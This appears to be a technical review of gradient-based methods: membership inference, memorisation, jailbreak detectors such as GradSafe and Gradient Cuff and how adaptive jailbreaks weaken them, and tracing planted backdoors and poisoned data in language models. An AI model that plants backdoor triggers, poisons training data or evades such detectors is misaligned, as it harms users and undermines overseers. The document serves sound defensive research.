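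Earlier studies had reported much better results, but many took their non-members from text newer than the model's training cutoff, so an attack could succeed by recognising newer text. A "blind" classifier, which classifies text without using the model, can check for this problem. In *Context-Aware Membership Inference Attacks against Pre-trained Large Language Models* (2024), a blind baseline had an AUROC of 0.79 on GitHub code, compared with 0.81 for the loss. At a strict threshold, however, the loss identified 37% of the members and the blind baseline identified none.

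These attacks did not use LiRA, which takes a lot of compute because it requires training many models. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) trained more than 4,000 reference models to test whether stronger attacks would do better. The models had 10 million to 1 billion parameters, and each trained on a random half of a fixed pool of web text, so members and non-members did not differ systematically.

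With 128 reference models per attack and one pass through an amount of data suited to the model's size, the AUROC ranged from 0.547 to 0.699. It did not rise steadily with size, as the 85-million-parameter model was the most vulnerable and the 489-million-parameter model the least. Repetition had a clearer effect, raising the AUROC for a 140-million-parameter model from 0.573 after one pass to 0.797 after ten. Texts seen late in training were easier to identify than those seen early.

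Calibrating the loss therefore gives a real signal of membership, but a modest one under ordinary training conditions. Work from 2026 has mostly confirmed this. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) concludes that earlier work overstated how well the attack works. Standard measures against overfitting removed much of its advantage without making the model less useful. When members were also rare among the candidates, a much smaller share of the flagged examples were true members, though the ranking remained informative.

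Reference-model attacks also require a lot of computation, and *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density* (2026) identifies retraining as the main obstacle to using them routinely. *Bayesian Low-Rank Posteriors for Scalable Membership Inference* (2026) describes an alternative that replaces the retrained models with plausible variations of the target model's own weights.

### Membership and verbatim recall

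A model can train on a text and still be very unlikely to reproduce it. Hayes and colleagues took the 1,000 texts that LiRA ranked as the most likely members for one model, of which 713 were members. They gave the model the first 50 tokens of each text and computed the probability that it would produce the next 50. The member easiest to reproduce had about a 1 in 100,000 chance per attempt, so an attacker would need about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success.

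Membership tests can also miss memorised content. Duan and colleagues changed a small fraction of the tokens in training texts, leaving the wording or meaning largely intact. The tests often classified these near-copies as non-members more confidently than they did texts the model had never seen. That classification is correct under a strict definition of membership, but a model that reproduces such content may still reveal private information.

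### Does the gradient norm add anything to the loss?

*On the Difficulty of Membership Inference Attacks* (2020) presents the same argument for using the gradient norm in membership inference that Lee and AlRegib made for familiar images: a network needs little change to fit what it has already learned. An early attack, in *Comprehensive Privacy Analysis of Deep Learning* (2018), gave a classifier the gradients and activations from each layer. According to *ImpMIA* (2025), that work found that the size of the gradient was the most informative part.

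The LiRA paper tested whether adding the gradient norm improves attacks that already use the model's confidence. Adding it raised the AUROC both for LiRA and for a single threshold on the loss. But it did not improve results at low false-positive rates, which matter most to someone who wants to be confident that a particular record was in the training data.

Norms from separate layers can provide more information. In *Pandora's White-Box*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) computed three norms of the gradient at each layer of a Pythia model, and the same norms of the gradient with respect to the input. They trained a classifier on these norms, using 10,000 known members and 10,000 known non-members. For a 1-billion-parameter model, the classifier identified 22% of members while wrongly flagging 0.5% of non-members. At the same false-positive rate, using the loss instead identified 0.25% of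 members, which is worse than guessing.

This classifier can use some information about direction, even though its inputs are norms. Suppose a network has two layers, whose gradient norms are 3 and 4 for one text and 4 and 3 for another. The whole gradient has norm 5 in both cases, but it is divided differently between the layers. Scaling both gradients to length one would preserve that difference, so the attack's success does not show that overall size is enough to identify members. The attack also used labelled members, which the loss test does not need.

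A newer method also uses where the large gradient entries are and how concentrated they are. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *From Unfamiliar to Familiar* that texts the model had trained on had smaller gradients, concentrated in fewer entries. With LLaMA-7B, their classifier had an AUROC of 0.96 on WikiMIA, a set of Wikipedia texts, compared with 0.69 for perplexity (the exponential of the average loss per token). On a set of book passages, perplexity did worse than chance for three of the five models, with AUROCs of 0.22 to 0.29, while the classifier scored 0.99.

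Removing the two features that measure size lowered the WikiMIA result only from 0.96 to 0.94. Other features also depend on the norm, so this does not show that the norm is dispensable. One of them counts the gradient entries below 0.000001, so shrinking the whole gradient raises the count. Zhang and colleagues found that this feature separated members from non-members best.

It is also unclear how much of the result reflects membership in the training data. A classifier trained on one dataset and tested on another had an AUROC of only 0.66 or 0.68, depending on which dataset was used for training. On a set of mathematics problems from the Pile, the method had an AUROC of 0.95 for LLaMA-7B, but LLaMA's developers did not list these problems among its training sources. The classifier may therefore have learned some other difference between the two groups of texts. On general web pages from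 the Pile, its AUROC was between 0.57 and 0.59.

### GraNd and a failed replication

GraNd, short for gradient norm, ranks training examples by how much they matter for learning. *Deep Learning on a Data Diet* (2021) introduced it to find examples that developers could remove from a training set. The score is the norm of an example's gradient, averaged over several training runs:

GraNd(x, y) = average of ‖gradient of the loss on (x, y)‖

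All the examples are in the training set, so GraNd measures their difficulty and cannot distinguish members from non-members. Typical pictures of a class from ordinary angles tended to score lowest, and blurry pictures or ones with odd backgrounds tended to score highest. A large gradient can therefore come from a difficult example that the model has already seen.

The most surprising claim was that GraNd worked at initialisation, before any training. Kirsch (2023), in *Does 'Deep Learning on a Data Diet' reproduce?*, could not replicate this on CIFAR-10. Choosing images by their initial GraNd scores did no better than choosing them at random.

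The formula for the output-layer gradient explains why. In a single-layer classifier, the activation is the image itself, so the gradient norm is ‖p − y‖ × ‖x‖. An untrained network with ten classes gives each class a probability of about 0.1, so the error norm ‖p − y‖ is √(0.9² + 9 × 0.1²) ≈ 0.95 for every image, whatever its label. The score therefore ranks images by their own norm. Kirsch also found a strong correlation between the score and the image norm in three implementations of deeper networks.

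The original result came from a software bug. When asked for the network at step 0, the code loaded the latest saved version instead, because it treated zero as if no step had been given. The "initial" scores therefore came from trained networks. GraNd did rank examples usefully after some training, about as well as a simpler score based only on the prediction error. The two scores were also strongly correlated, so these tests gave little sign that the full gradient norm added much information beyond the prediction error.

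### Tests that use direction

The self-influence attack, which *ImpMIA* describes, measures how strongly training on an example would affect its own loss. Apart from its sign, the quantity is

self-influence = gᵀ H⁻¹ g

Here g is the example's gradient and H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Suppose the curvature is 4 along the first coordinate and 1 along the second. The gradients (2, 0) and (0, 2) both have norm 2, but their self-influences are 1 and 4. A self-influence near zero suggests that the model was trained on the example. The attack's developers reported that it worked even when training used heavily altered copies of each image, where gradient-norm attacks fail. The score still depends on the norm, since doubling g quadruples it.

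Audits of differentially private training rely more clearly on direction. Differential privacy limits how much any one example can affect the trained model. The usual training method clips each example's gradient to a maximum length and adds Gaussian noise to the update (*Membership Inference Attack Susceptibility of Clinical Language Models*, 2021). An auditor can insert a test example with a known gradient direction v and compute the dot product of the update with v.

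Suppose the maximum length is 1, the noise has a standard deviation of 1 in each entry, and the other examples' gradients are perpendicular to v. The dot product averages 1 if the test example was in the batch and 0 if it was not, with a standard deviation of 1 either way. This gives an AUROC of 0.76 for a single update, and summing the dot products from 25 independent updates raises it above 0.99.

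The norm of the update can't reveal whether the test example was included. In a model with a million weights, the noise alone has a norm of about 1,000, which varies by about 0.71 between updates. The test example raises the norm by only 0.0005 on average, so the AUROC is 0.50, no better than chance. The dot product works because the auditor knows which direction to check and has access to the updates. With only the finished model and a suspicious text, it is much harder to tell whether the model was trained on that text.

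### Where memorised paragraphs leave gradients

*Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models* (Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues, 2024) compared paragraphs that were all in the training data, so differences in membership could not affect the result. The researchers gave GPT-Neo, a language model with 125 million parameters, the first 50 tokens of each paragraph. The model reproduced the next 50 exactly for 442 paragraphs, which they classed as memorised. For 12,422 others, it matched at most the first 10 of those tokens.

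The researchers recorded the largest gradient entry in each part of the network for 50 memorised and 50 non-memorised paragraphs. Overall, the non-memorised paragraphs had larger gradients, as expected from their higher loss. The memorised paragraphs had relatively more of their gradient in the lower layers, near the input. The abstract and a figure caption disagree about whether their gradients there were also larger in absolute terms.

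To test whether these locations matter, the researchers tried to make the model forget memorised paragraphs while leaving its other output unchanged. Updating only the 0.1% of weights with the largest gradients for this goal worked at least as well as updating all of them. Updating a random 0.1% did not work. The researchers also singled out one attention head in a low layer that attended mainly to rare tokens.

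*Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) studies how gradients align during training and adds evidence that the lower layers play a role in memorisation. In Pythia-1B, memorised texts were most sensitive to changes in the lower layers throughout training. In the feed-forward layers, their gradient self-alignment was about twice that of control texts. But *Guess or Recall?* (2025) notes that other researchers reduced verbatim recall by switching off attention in the highest layers, so which layers matter may depend on the kind of memorisation.

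### A direct comparison in image generators

No published test appears to compare the norm and the cosine similarity of the same parameter gradients as signs of memorisation in a language model. The closest comparison is in *Detecting and Mitigating Memorization in Diffusion Models through Anisotropy of the Log-Probability* (Asthana and Belagiannis, 2026), which covers image generators and uses gradients with respect to the image.

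At each step, a diffusion model estimates how to change a noisy image to make it more probable, once with the text prompt and once without. The difference between the two vectors shows how the prompt steers the image. This difference tends to have a large norm for a memorised prompt, because the prompt pulls the image strongly towards one training image. A large norm is therefore a sign of memorisation here, whereas the usual sign that an example was in the training data is a small parameter gradient.

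The directional score is the cosine similarity between this difference and the vector without the prompt. Near a memorised image, both should point towards that image. Asthana and Belagiannis tested the two scores on two versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion, with 500 ordinary prompts and either 500 or 219 memorised ones. The table shows AUROCs and the share of memorised prompts detected at a false-positive rate of 1%.

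| Score | v1.4, AUROC | v1.4, detected | v2.0, AUROC | v2.0, detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norm | 0.976 | 89.6% | 0.948 | 73.9% |
| Cosine similarity | 0.923 | 42.4% | 0.779 | 41.6% |
| Both | 0.992 | 93.4% | 0.952 | 74.9% |

The norm alone worked clearly better than direction alone, and combining them improved the result slightly. But the researchers computed the norm at the model's setting for heavy noise and the cosine at its setting for light noise, so the comparison is not between two properties of the same vector. At the light-noise setting, the norms of memorised and ordinary prompts overlapped much more. Cosine similarity did worst on v2.0, where most memorised prompts reproduce only part of a training image. The rest of the picture can vary, so the two vectors need not point towards the same image.

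## Do harmful prompts and harmful training examples stand out by gradient size or by gradient direction?

Harmful prompts can stand out by either the size or the direction of a gradient if the loss concerns whether the model complies or refuses. For harmful training examples, direction is often more useful, because a few examples with very large gradients top every ranking that includes size. But larger gradients change the model more. In one set of tests, neither the dot product nor the cosine of ordinary gradients could find training examples that planted a hidden trigger.

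### GradSafe compares directions

A jailbreak is a prompt designed to make a safety-trained language model comply with a request it would normally refuse. Xie, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *GradSafe*, detect harmful prompts, including jailbreaks, by the direction in which training the model to comply would push its weights. They set up the detector once, using two safe and two unsafe reference prompts:

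1. They pair each reference prompt with the reply "Sure" and compute the gradient of the loss on that reply with respect to the model's weights.
2. They cut every gradient matrix into its rows and columns, which gives about 2.5 million slices for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model.
3. For each slice, they average the gradients of the two unsafe prompts to get a reference direction, and compute the cosine similarity of each of the four prompts with it.
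4. They keep the slices where the average cosine of the unsafe prompts is more than 1 above that of the safe prompts.

To score a new prompt, the detector pairs it with "Sure", computes the cosine between the resulting gradient and the reference direction in each of these slices, and averages the results. It classifies prompts that score above 0.25 as unsafe.

A cosine can't exceed 1, so a gap of more than 1 means the safe prompts have a negative average cosine. In the selected slices, complying with a safe request therefore pushes the weights roughly the opposite way from complying with an unsafe one. About 12% of the rows and 4% of the columns have a gap this large. The unsafe prompts' agreement with their own average is weaker evidence, because even two perpendicular vectors of equal length each have a cosine of 0.71 with their average.

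The researchers tested GradSafe on ToxicChat, a set of real user prompts, and on XSTest, which has 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones used to test for overcaution. The table shows precision, the share of flagged prompts that are unsafe, and recall, the share of unsafe prompts that the detector flags. Llama Guard is a version of Llama 2 fine-tuned on about 10,000 prompts and responses to recognise unsafe content.

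| Detector | ToxicChat, precision | ToxicChat, recall | XSTest, precision | XSTest, recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradSafe | 75.3% | 66.7% | 85.6% | 95.0% |
| Llama Guard | 74.4% | 39.6% | 81.3% | 82.5% |
| GPT-4, asked directly | 47.5% | 83.1% | 87.8% | 97.0% |
| Llama 2, asked directly | 24.1% | 82.2% | 50.9% | 99.0% |

On XSTest, GradSafe flagged 190 of the 200 unsafe prompts and about 32 of the 250 safe ones, a false-positive rate of 13%.

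Gradient direction was much less useful for detecting harmful prompts with a poorly chosen reply, model or set of weights. Xie and colleagues measured detection by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect detector and about 0.44 for random guessing on XSTest. On XSTest, GradSafe scored 0.936 with the reply "Sure" and 0.914 with "I'm sorry", but only 0.687 with the neutral reply "I". It scored 0.574 with a version of Llama 2 that had no safety training. On ToxicChat, using the cosine of the whole gradient instead of the selected slices lowered the score from 0.755 to 0.633.

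The choice of unsafe reference prompts also mattered. With two prompts drawn at random from a pool of ten, the XSTest score averaged 0.911 with a standard deviation of 0.042. Using all ten gave 0.932.

### Gradient Cuff measures a norm

Hu, Chen and Ho (2024), in *Gradient Cuff*, use the norm of a different gradient. Their refusal loss is the probability that the model does not refuse a prompt, so it is 1 for a prompt that the model always answers and 0 for one it always refuses. The detector estimates this loss and its gradient by sampling:

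1. The model answers the prompt ten times, and a keyword check counts the refusals. If the refusal loss f is below 0.5, the detector rejects the prompt.
2. Otherwise, the detector adds a small random vector to the embedding of every token in the prompt. (An embedding is the vector that represents a token at the model's input.) The model answers ten more times, which gives a new value of f.
3. The detector repeats this with ten random vectors u₁ to u₁₀ and estimates the gradient as g = Σ_i [(f(e + μu_i) − f(e)) / μ] u_i. Here e stands for the original embeddings and μ is 0.02.
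4. It rejects the prompt if ‖g‖ is above a threshold, which the researchers set on harmless prompts so that the two checks together reject at most 5% of them.

If the model never refuses a request for a cake recipe, whichever random vector the detector adds, then every f is 1, every difference is 0 and the norm is 0. If the model refuses another prompt in two of ten answers, and each random vector changes the number of refusals by one, then each difference is 0.1, and dividing by 0.02 gives 5. If the ten random vectors have 4,096 entries each, they have norms of about 64 and are nearly perpendicular, so the estimated gradient has a norm of about 64 × 5 × √10, or 1,000.

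The test used 100 harmless user queries and 100 harmful instructions turned into jailbreaks in six ways. The table shows how much the norm added to the first check.

| Model | Checks | Jailbreaks rejected | Harmless queries rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | Loss only | 69.8% | 1.2% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | Loss and norm | 88.3% | 2.2% |
| Vicuna 7B | Loss only | 29.6% | 0.8% |
| Vicuna 7B | Loss and norm | 74.3% | 3.4% |

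With a stricter threshold for the norm, Vicuna rejected 53.6% of the jailbreaks and only 1.0% of the harmless queries, so the gain doesn't come only from rejecting more prompts of every kind. The results were less stable against attacks that took the detector into account. For one kind of jailbreak on Vicuna, the rejection rate fell from 69.4% to 35.6%.

### Why the norm works here

The norm of an ordinary language-model gradient mostly reflects how surprising and how long the text is. The refusal loss measures only whether the model refuses, so a large gradient means that a small change to the prompt can change that outcome. A safety-trained model answers a request for a cake recipe however it is worded, but its response to a jailbreak can be close to the boundary between complying and refusing. Because the loss already distinguishes refusing from complying, the detector doesn't need a reference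 direction.

Sampling noise probably also helps the norm check. If the model refuses a prompt 30% of the time and the random vectors have no effect, the true gradient is zero. Two estimates of f from ten answers each would still differ by about 0.20 (one standard deviation), which is twice the change in the example above, and the estimated norm would be about 2,000. A prompt that the model never refuses produces no such noise. The norm check may therefore partly detect prompts that the model refuses occasionally, which a stricter limit on f could also catch. Hu and colleagues prove that the estimate becomes more accurate with more samples, but each prompt already takes up to 110 answers.

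GradSafe also depends on the choice of loss, and it performs poorly when the reply is "I". It needs the gradient's direction because it uses the ordinary loss on a fixed reply. The gradient for "Sure" can be large even when the prompt is harmless, because the model would have begun its answer with another word.

### Later tests of both detectors

*SelfGrader* (2026) compared GradSafe and Gradient Cuff on Llama 3 8B Instruct, using six kinds of jailbreak. On average, GradSafe let 62.9% through and Gradient Cuff let 7.7% through. GradSafe let through between 5% and 99.3%, depending on the kind of jailbreak, while Gradient Cuff let through at most 16.1% of any kind. Gradient Cuff took 39.8 seconds, compared with 3.2 for GradSafe.

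This does not show that norms are better than directions for detecting jailbreaks. The percentages include missed jailbreaks but not false alarms, so they depend on each detector's threshold. Gradient Cuff also checks the value of the refusal loss before it uses the gradient. This first check probably rejected many of the attacks, since they succeeded only 10.0% of the time on average even without a detector.

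*Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026) adapted GradSafe to multi-turn conversations. The detector performed well when the harmless conversations were synthetic but substantially worse when they came from WildChat, a collection of real user conversations with chatbots. Thresholds chosen on the synthetic data did not transfer. Scoring a short window of recent turns separated harmful from harmless conversations better than scoring the full history. Results also varied with the model. The 2024 tests used single prompts, so their error rates are a poor guide to how either detector would perform in a long conversation.

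### How one training example can top every ranking

Data attribution means finding the training examples responsible for something a model does, such as giving a harmful answer. A common method follows from how training works. A step on a training example with gradient g_train changes the weights by −η g_train, where η is the learning rate. The loss on a test example with gradient g_test then changes by approximately

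−η (g_test · g_train)

A large positive dot product therefore means that training on the first example helped the model produce the second. But the dot product is the cosine similarity times both norms, so a training example can score highly just because its gradient is large. The table shows three training examples and two test examples. The test examples' gradients are (1, 0) and (0, 1).

| Training example | Gradient | Norm | Dot products with the two tests | Cosines with the two tests |
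|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 0) | 2 | 2 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| B | (0, 2) | 2 | 0 and 2 | 0 and 1 |
| C | (10, 10) | 14.1 | 10 and 10 | 0.71 and 0.71 |

C is the most influential example for both tests by dot product, although the tests have nothing in common. Cosine ranks A first for the first test and B first for the second. C's gradient is so large that C would outscore A by dot product on the first test at any angle below 82°.

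In *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations*, Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020) found the same problem in trained classifiers. Across six datasets of images, text and tables, they looked up the most relevant training example for each test example. When they compared gradients by cosine, 99.6% of the time this training example belonged to the class the model had predicted, compared with 70.1% for the dot product. The dot product kept selecting the few training examples with extremely large gradients, whatever their class.

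The class test favours gradient cosine to some extent, because a gradient depends on the label. In a simple classifier, the prediction errors of two examples can have a negative cosine only if their labels differ. Hanawa and colleagues therefore also merged the classes at random into two groups, trained on the groups and checked whether the selected example came from the same original class. The cosine succeeded 75.3% of the time and the dot product 40.3%. The prediction errors alone did about as well as chance, so the useful information must have been in the rest of the gradient.

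Activations showed the same pattern. At the last hidden layer, cosine similarity selected an example of the predicted class 88.8% of the time, compared with 57.9% for the dot product.

### Does normalising discard real influence?

The argument for keeping the norm is that C has more influence than A. With a learning rate of 0.01, a step on C lowers the first test's loss by about 0.10, five times as much as a step on A, which lowers it by about 0.02. Cosine still ranks A first.

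Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite (2020), in *RelatIF*, measured this trade-off by retraining models. They started from influence functions, which estimate the effect of an example on the fully trained model instead of on one training step:

influence = g_testᵀ H⁻¹ g_train

H is again the Hessian, and H⁻¹ g_train gives the size and direction of the change in the model's parameters when a training example receives more or less weight. One version of RelatIF divides the influence by the norm of this change, which ranks examples in the same order as the cosine between the change and the test gradient. The top-ranked example is the one that would most affect the test loss if every example could move the parameters by the same distance.

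For 10,000 test images from CIFAR-10, ordinary influence selected only 2,279 different training images as the most influential, while RelatIF selected 8,264. The model gave the correct label an average probability of 0.43 for the first group and 0.92 for the second, so ordinary influence tended to select images that were hard for the model to classify or had the wrong label. In a classifier that predicted the language of a surname, the top examples for the Russian name Vasyukov under ordinary influence were Russian names that the model had misclassified as Japanese. RelatIF returned names similar to Vasyukov, such as Gasyukov and Tzarakov.

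The researchers then removed the top training example for each of 100 handwritten digits and retrained the classifier each time. The table shows the average effects.

| How they chose the removed example | Change in the test digit's loss | Norm of the change in weights | Overall change in training losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence | 0.0106 | 0.039 | 0.879 |
| RelatIF | 0.0084 | 0.004 | 0.080 |
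| Nearest neighbour | 0.0048 | 0.003 | 0.044 |

The examples with high ordinary influence changed the model about ten times as much as those from RelatIF, so normalising does discard real influence on the model as a whole. But their effect on the test digit was only slightly larger, and the difference of 0.0022 is smaller than the standard error of either average.

A measure that includes the gradient norm is better for finding the training data that did the most damage, because mislabelled and unusual examples often have large gradients. The cosine, which ignores the norm, is usually better for explaining why a model gave a particular answer. Barshan and colleagues suggest that a data scientist cleaning a dataset may want to see the results of both.

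### LESS and the bias towards short examples

In language models, averaging over tokens gives short responses larger gradients, so the dot product favours them even if they are neither unusual nor mislabelled. *LESS* (Xia, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) deals with this when selecting training data to teach a model a particular skill. It computes the update that Adam, the usual training algorithm for language models, would make for each candidate example. It then takes the cosine between this update and the average gradient of a few examples of the skill, and sums the results over several saved versions of the model.

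The table shows the performance of Llama 2 7B after training on 5% of about 270,000 examples. Brackets give the average length of the selected responses in tokens. MMLU is a multiple-choice test, TyDiQA tests reading in several languages, and BBH contains difficult reasoning problems.

| Test | Random selection | Dot product | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 46.5 (105) | 47.3 (11) | 50.2 (15) |
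| TyDiQA | 52.7 (105) | 52.3 (20) | 56.2 (44) |
| BBH | 38.9 (105) | 37.4 (19) | 41.5 (101) |

Selecting by dot product did worse than random selection on two of the three tests. Selecting by cosine similarity chose short responses for MMLU, where the answer is a single letter, and much longer ones for BBH, where the model has to write out its reasoning, so it did not simply favour longer responses.

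Xia and colleagues stress that this is not a failure of the influence formula, since a short example can lower the test loss more in one step. But a model trained only on short examples doesn't learn to write long answers. They suggest that selecting individual tokens would be more accurate, because only some tokens in a long response help, but this would take too much computation. Using cosine similarity is a correction that takes less computation, and Wang and colleagues likewise scale gradients to norm one when they look for reward hacking.

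### Tracing harmful answers to training data

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, tested whether such methods can find the training data behind undesired behaviour. They added bad examples to ordinary instructions and fine-tuned three language models on the mixture. One set contained harmful requests with compliant answers. Another contained a backdoor, which trained the model to insult the user when a trigger appeared in the prompt. Two more sets contained false facts, with "Na" in place of silver and Korea in place of Canada.

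The researchers also introduced representation gradient tracing (RepT), which uses two vectors from one layer. The first is the activation at the last token of the prompt. The second is the gradient of the loss with respect to the activation at the first token of the response, which shows how to change that activation to make the response more likely. RepT joins them into one vector and ranks training examples by their cosine similarity with an example of the bad behaviour.

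The table shows the area under the precision-recall curve for Llama 2 7B. A random ranking would score roughly the share of bad examples. TracIn is a dot-product method, and its rescaled version first brings all gradients to a similar size.

| Bad examples | Share of the data | TracIn | TracIn, rescaled | LESS | RepT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 5% | 0.117 | 0.332 | 0.591 | 1.000 |
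| Backdoor | 5% | 0.062 | 0.080 | 0.087 | 1.000 |
| "Na" for silver | 10% | 0.550 | 0.354 | 0.250 | 0.988 |
| Korea for Canada | 10% | 0.542 | 0.452 | 0.391 | 0.962 |

In all three models, rescaling helped find the harmful answers but made it harder to find the false facts. The norm probably helped with the false facts only because most of them were single sentences and the dot product is biased towards short responses.

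Li and colleagues found that RepT worked consistently well with both the dot product and the cosine, so its advantage does not come from using the cosine. RepT takes its vector from two token positions instead of averaging over the whole response, and the vector's norm stayed stable as responses grew longer. Combining the activation and the gradient worked better than using either alone.

The norm still has some effect within RepT, because the cosine is computed after the activation and gradient are joined into one vector. If the activation part's norm were 100 times the gradient part's, the result would depend almost entirely on the activation.

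RepT can also show which words in a training example matter. It scales the gradient at each token to length one and compares it with the gradients of the bad response. When a model answered that element 47 is "Na", this comparison highlighted "Na" in the training examples that had caused the error.

These near-perfect scores come from an easier task than most real investigations. RepT must start from an example of the bad behaviour, and each planted set contained many examples of one distinct kind. A training example counted as correct if it came from the planted set, so the scores are evidence that RepT recognises related data, but not that it measures how much each example changed the model.

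### Do poisoned examples have unusual gradients?

Data poisoning means adding training examples that make a model misbehave, as the backdoor set did. In *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping*, Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020) looked for signs common to all such attacks. They made two kinds of poison from small pictures of clothing. One was 100 pictures of dresses blended with coats but labelled as dresses. The other was pictures with a white square in one corner, all labelled as coats.

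The poisoned pictures had larger gradients than the clean ones, and their gradients pointed in different directions. Both differences grew as the poison became stronger. The difference in norm was larger when the blended pictures were added to training after the model had trained on clean data, because the clean gradients had become small.

Direction was less consistent than norm across types of attack. Hong and colleagues surveyed earlier attacks and listed large differences in both norm and direction for those that lower a model's overall accuracy. For attacks that target only particular inputs, they listed a large difference in norm but an "Unstable / High" difference in direction.

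These experiments compared average gradients, so they do not show that a threshold could separate individual poisoned pictures from difficult or mislabelled clean ones.

The researchers used the result to limit damage instead of removing suspicious examples. They clipped the norm of each gradient and added noise, as differentially private training does. This halved the accuracy lost to randomly changed labels and stopped a targeted attack that used a single poisoned example. It was relatively ineffective against the strongest attack on overall accuracy, even though that attack's poisoned gradients still differed from the clean ones.

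The backdoor results from Li and colleagues show that these signs do not carry over reliably to language models. The poisoned and clean examples were very similar, and both the dot product and cosine of parameter gradients ranked them only slightly better than chance. The test measured similarity to a known bad response, so it does not rule out that the gradients are unusual in some other way.

*GradSentry* (2026) looks for such a feature in the output-layer gradient of each example before fine-tuning begins. It uses spectral entropy, which measures how evenly a gradient matrix spreads over independent directions. The entropy is 0.17 when four directions have shares of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, and 1.39 when each has a share of 0.25. Doubling the gradient changes neither figure, so the measure does not depend on the norm. It also needs no reference direction.

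The reasoning is that clean examples mostly reinforce patterns the model already has, so their gradients concentrate in a few dominant directions, while a backdoor example has to serve two objectives at once, which spreads its gradient over more directions. Response length may also affect the entropy. The output-layer gradient for one token is the product of one error vector and one activation vector, so it has only one independent direction and an entropy of zero. A longer response's gradient can spread over more directions even without a backdoor.

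## Do language models store concepts such as truth and toxicity in activation length or in angle?

In tests on seven language models, the direction of an activation indicated whether a text was true, positive or toxic, while its norm carried almost no information about these concepts. The norm does affect how well a model works when researchers alter its activations. The norm may also reflect other properties, such as how unfamiliar a prompt is, but the evidence is much weaker.

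### Three probes on the same activations

Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, trained three linear probes for each concept: one on the raw activation h, one on the activation scaled to length one, h/‖h‖, and one on only the norm, ‖h‖. If the norm contained the concept, the norm-only probe would detect it, and the probe on scaled activations might be less accurate than the one on raw activations.

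The seven models came from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families and had 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. The four datasets were TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions; SST-2 and IMDB, which contain positive and negative film reviews; and CivilComments, which contains toxic and harmless online comments. The table shows accuracies averaged over the seven models.

| Dataset | Concept | Raw | Unit length | Norm only |
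|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | truthfulness | 73.6% | 73.7% | 54.0% |
| SST-2 | sentiment | 88.1% | 88.1% | 50.3% |
| IMDB | sentiment | 84.9% | 84.8% | 52.2% |
| CivilComments | toxicity | 79.0% | 78.9% | 51.3% |

In all 28 combinations of model and dataset, the raw and unit-length probes scored within 0.9 percentage points of each other. The norm-only probes scored between 45.2% and 57.9%, and guessing gives about 50%. A trained classifier has little reason other than chance to do worse than guessing, so the lowest scores suggest that chance can move these figures by several points.

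TruthfulQA may be an exception. The norm-only probe scored above 50% for all seven models, which could be a weak signal, but the models were tested on the same questions, so the seven results are not independent.

For most of these models, the match between raw and unit-length probes is weaker evidence than it looks. If all activations have nearly the same norm, scaling them to length one is almost the same as dividing them by a constant, which removes no information. The comparison is more informative for models whose activation norms vary widely.

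### How much norms vary

Aparin and Gaintseva measured the variation in the norm as its standard deviation divided by its average. The table shows the results for five of the models, taken three quarters of the way through each model and averaged over ten collections of text.

| Model | Last prompt token | All prompt tokens | Generated tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 8.0% | 140.0% | 12.5% |
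| Llama 3.1 8B, base version | 8.8% | 126.1% | 89.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 8.8% | 149.6% | 15.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 7.2% | 478.8% | 11.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B Instruct | 52.7% | 99.6% | 21.1% |

Norms vary hugely across all prompt tokens in Llama and Qwen, largely because of attention sinks at the start of the text. If one token has norm 10,000 and 99 others have norm 100, the standard deviation is 495% of the mean. A study that pools all tokens would therefore report very different variation from a study of the same model that uses only the last token.

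Gemma's norms varied far more at the last prompt token, by between 17% for biomedical questions and 88% for scientific papers. Aparin and Gaintseva attribute this mainly to Gemma's design, which also normalises the output of each sublayer. Yet the norm-only probes for Gemma were only 46.6% to 51.7% accurate, so the variation in norm did not follow truthfulness, sentiment or toxicity.

Unrelated variation in the norm can hide a real difference. Suppose toxic comments have an average norm of 105 and harmless ones an average of 100. The norm has an AUROC of 0.76 if the standard deviation within each group is 5, but only 0.53 if it is 50.

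Gemma, the model that best tests the role of the norm, is also the model where the directional probes did worst, with raw accuracies from 57.6% for truthfulness to 75.4% for the IMDB reviews. Linear probes detected less signal in Gemma, in either norm or direction, than in the other models.

Norms also differ between model families. *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (2026) measured residual stream norms at the first layer and found them large in the StarCoder and Pythia families and smallest in OpenLLaMA. Three generations of OLMo models had similar norms, which the paper attributes to their shared training recipe. A norm threshold chosen for one family is therefore unlikely to suit another.

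### What a fair comparison needs

For an activation with 4,096 entries, the norm-only probe learns one weight and a threshold, while the full probe learns 4,096 weights and a threshold. The full probe can perfectly separate up to 4,097 activations in general position even if their labels are random, so its accuracy on its training data is very weak evidence that the activations encode the concept.

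If researchers shuffle the training labels, the probe should perform at chance on held-out examples, however many weights it has. Extra weights alone therefore cannot explain 88% accuracy on held-out reviews. But they do let training select the best of a vast number of directions, which the norm-only probe cannot do, and some of those directions follow the topic or the length of the text.

A random direction is a fairer comparison for the norm than the best direction is, because the norm and a random direction each give one number chosen without using the labels. In the earlier example of two Gaussian populations that differ by a shift of length 3, the norm had an AUROC of 0.53, far below the best direction's 0.98 but slightly above the 0.51 or so expected from a typical random direction.

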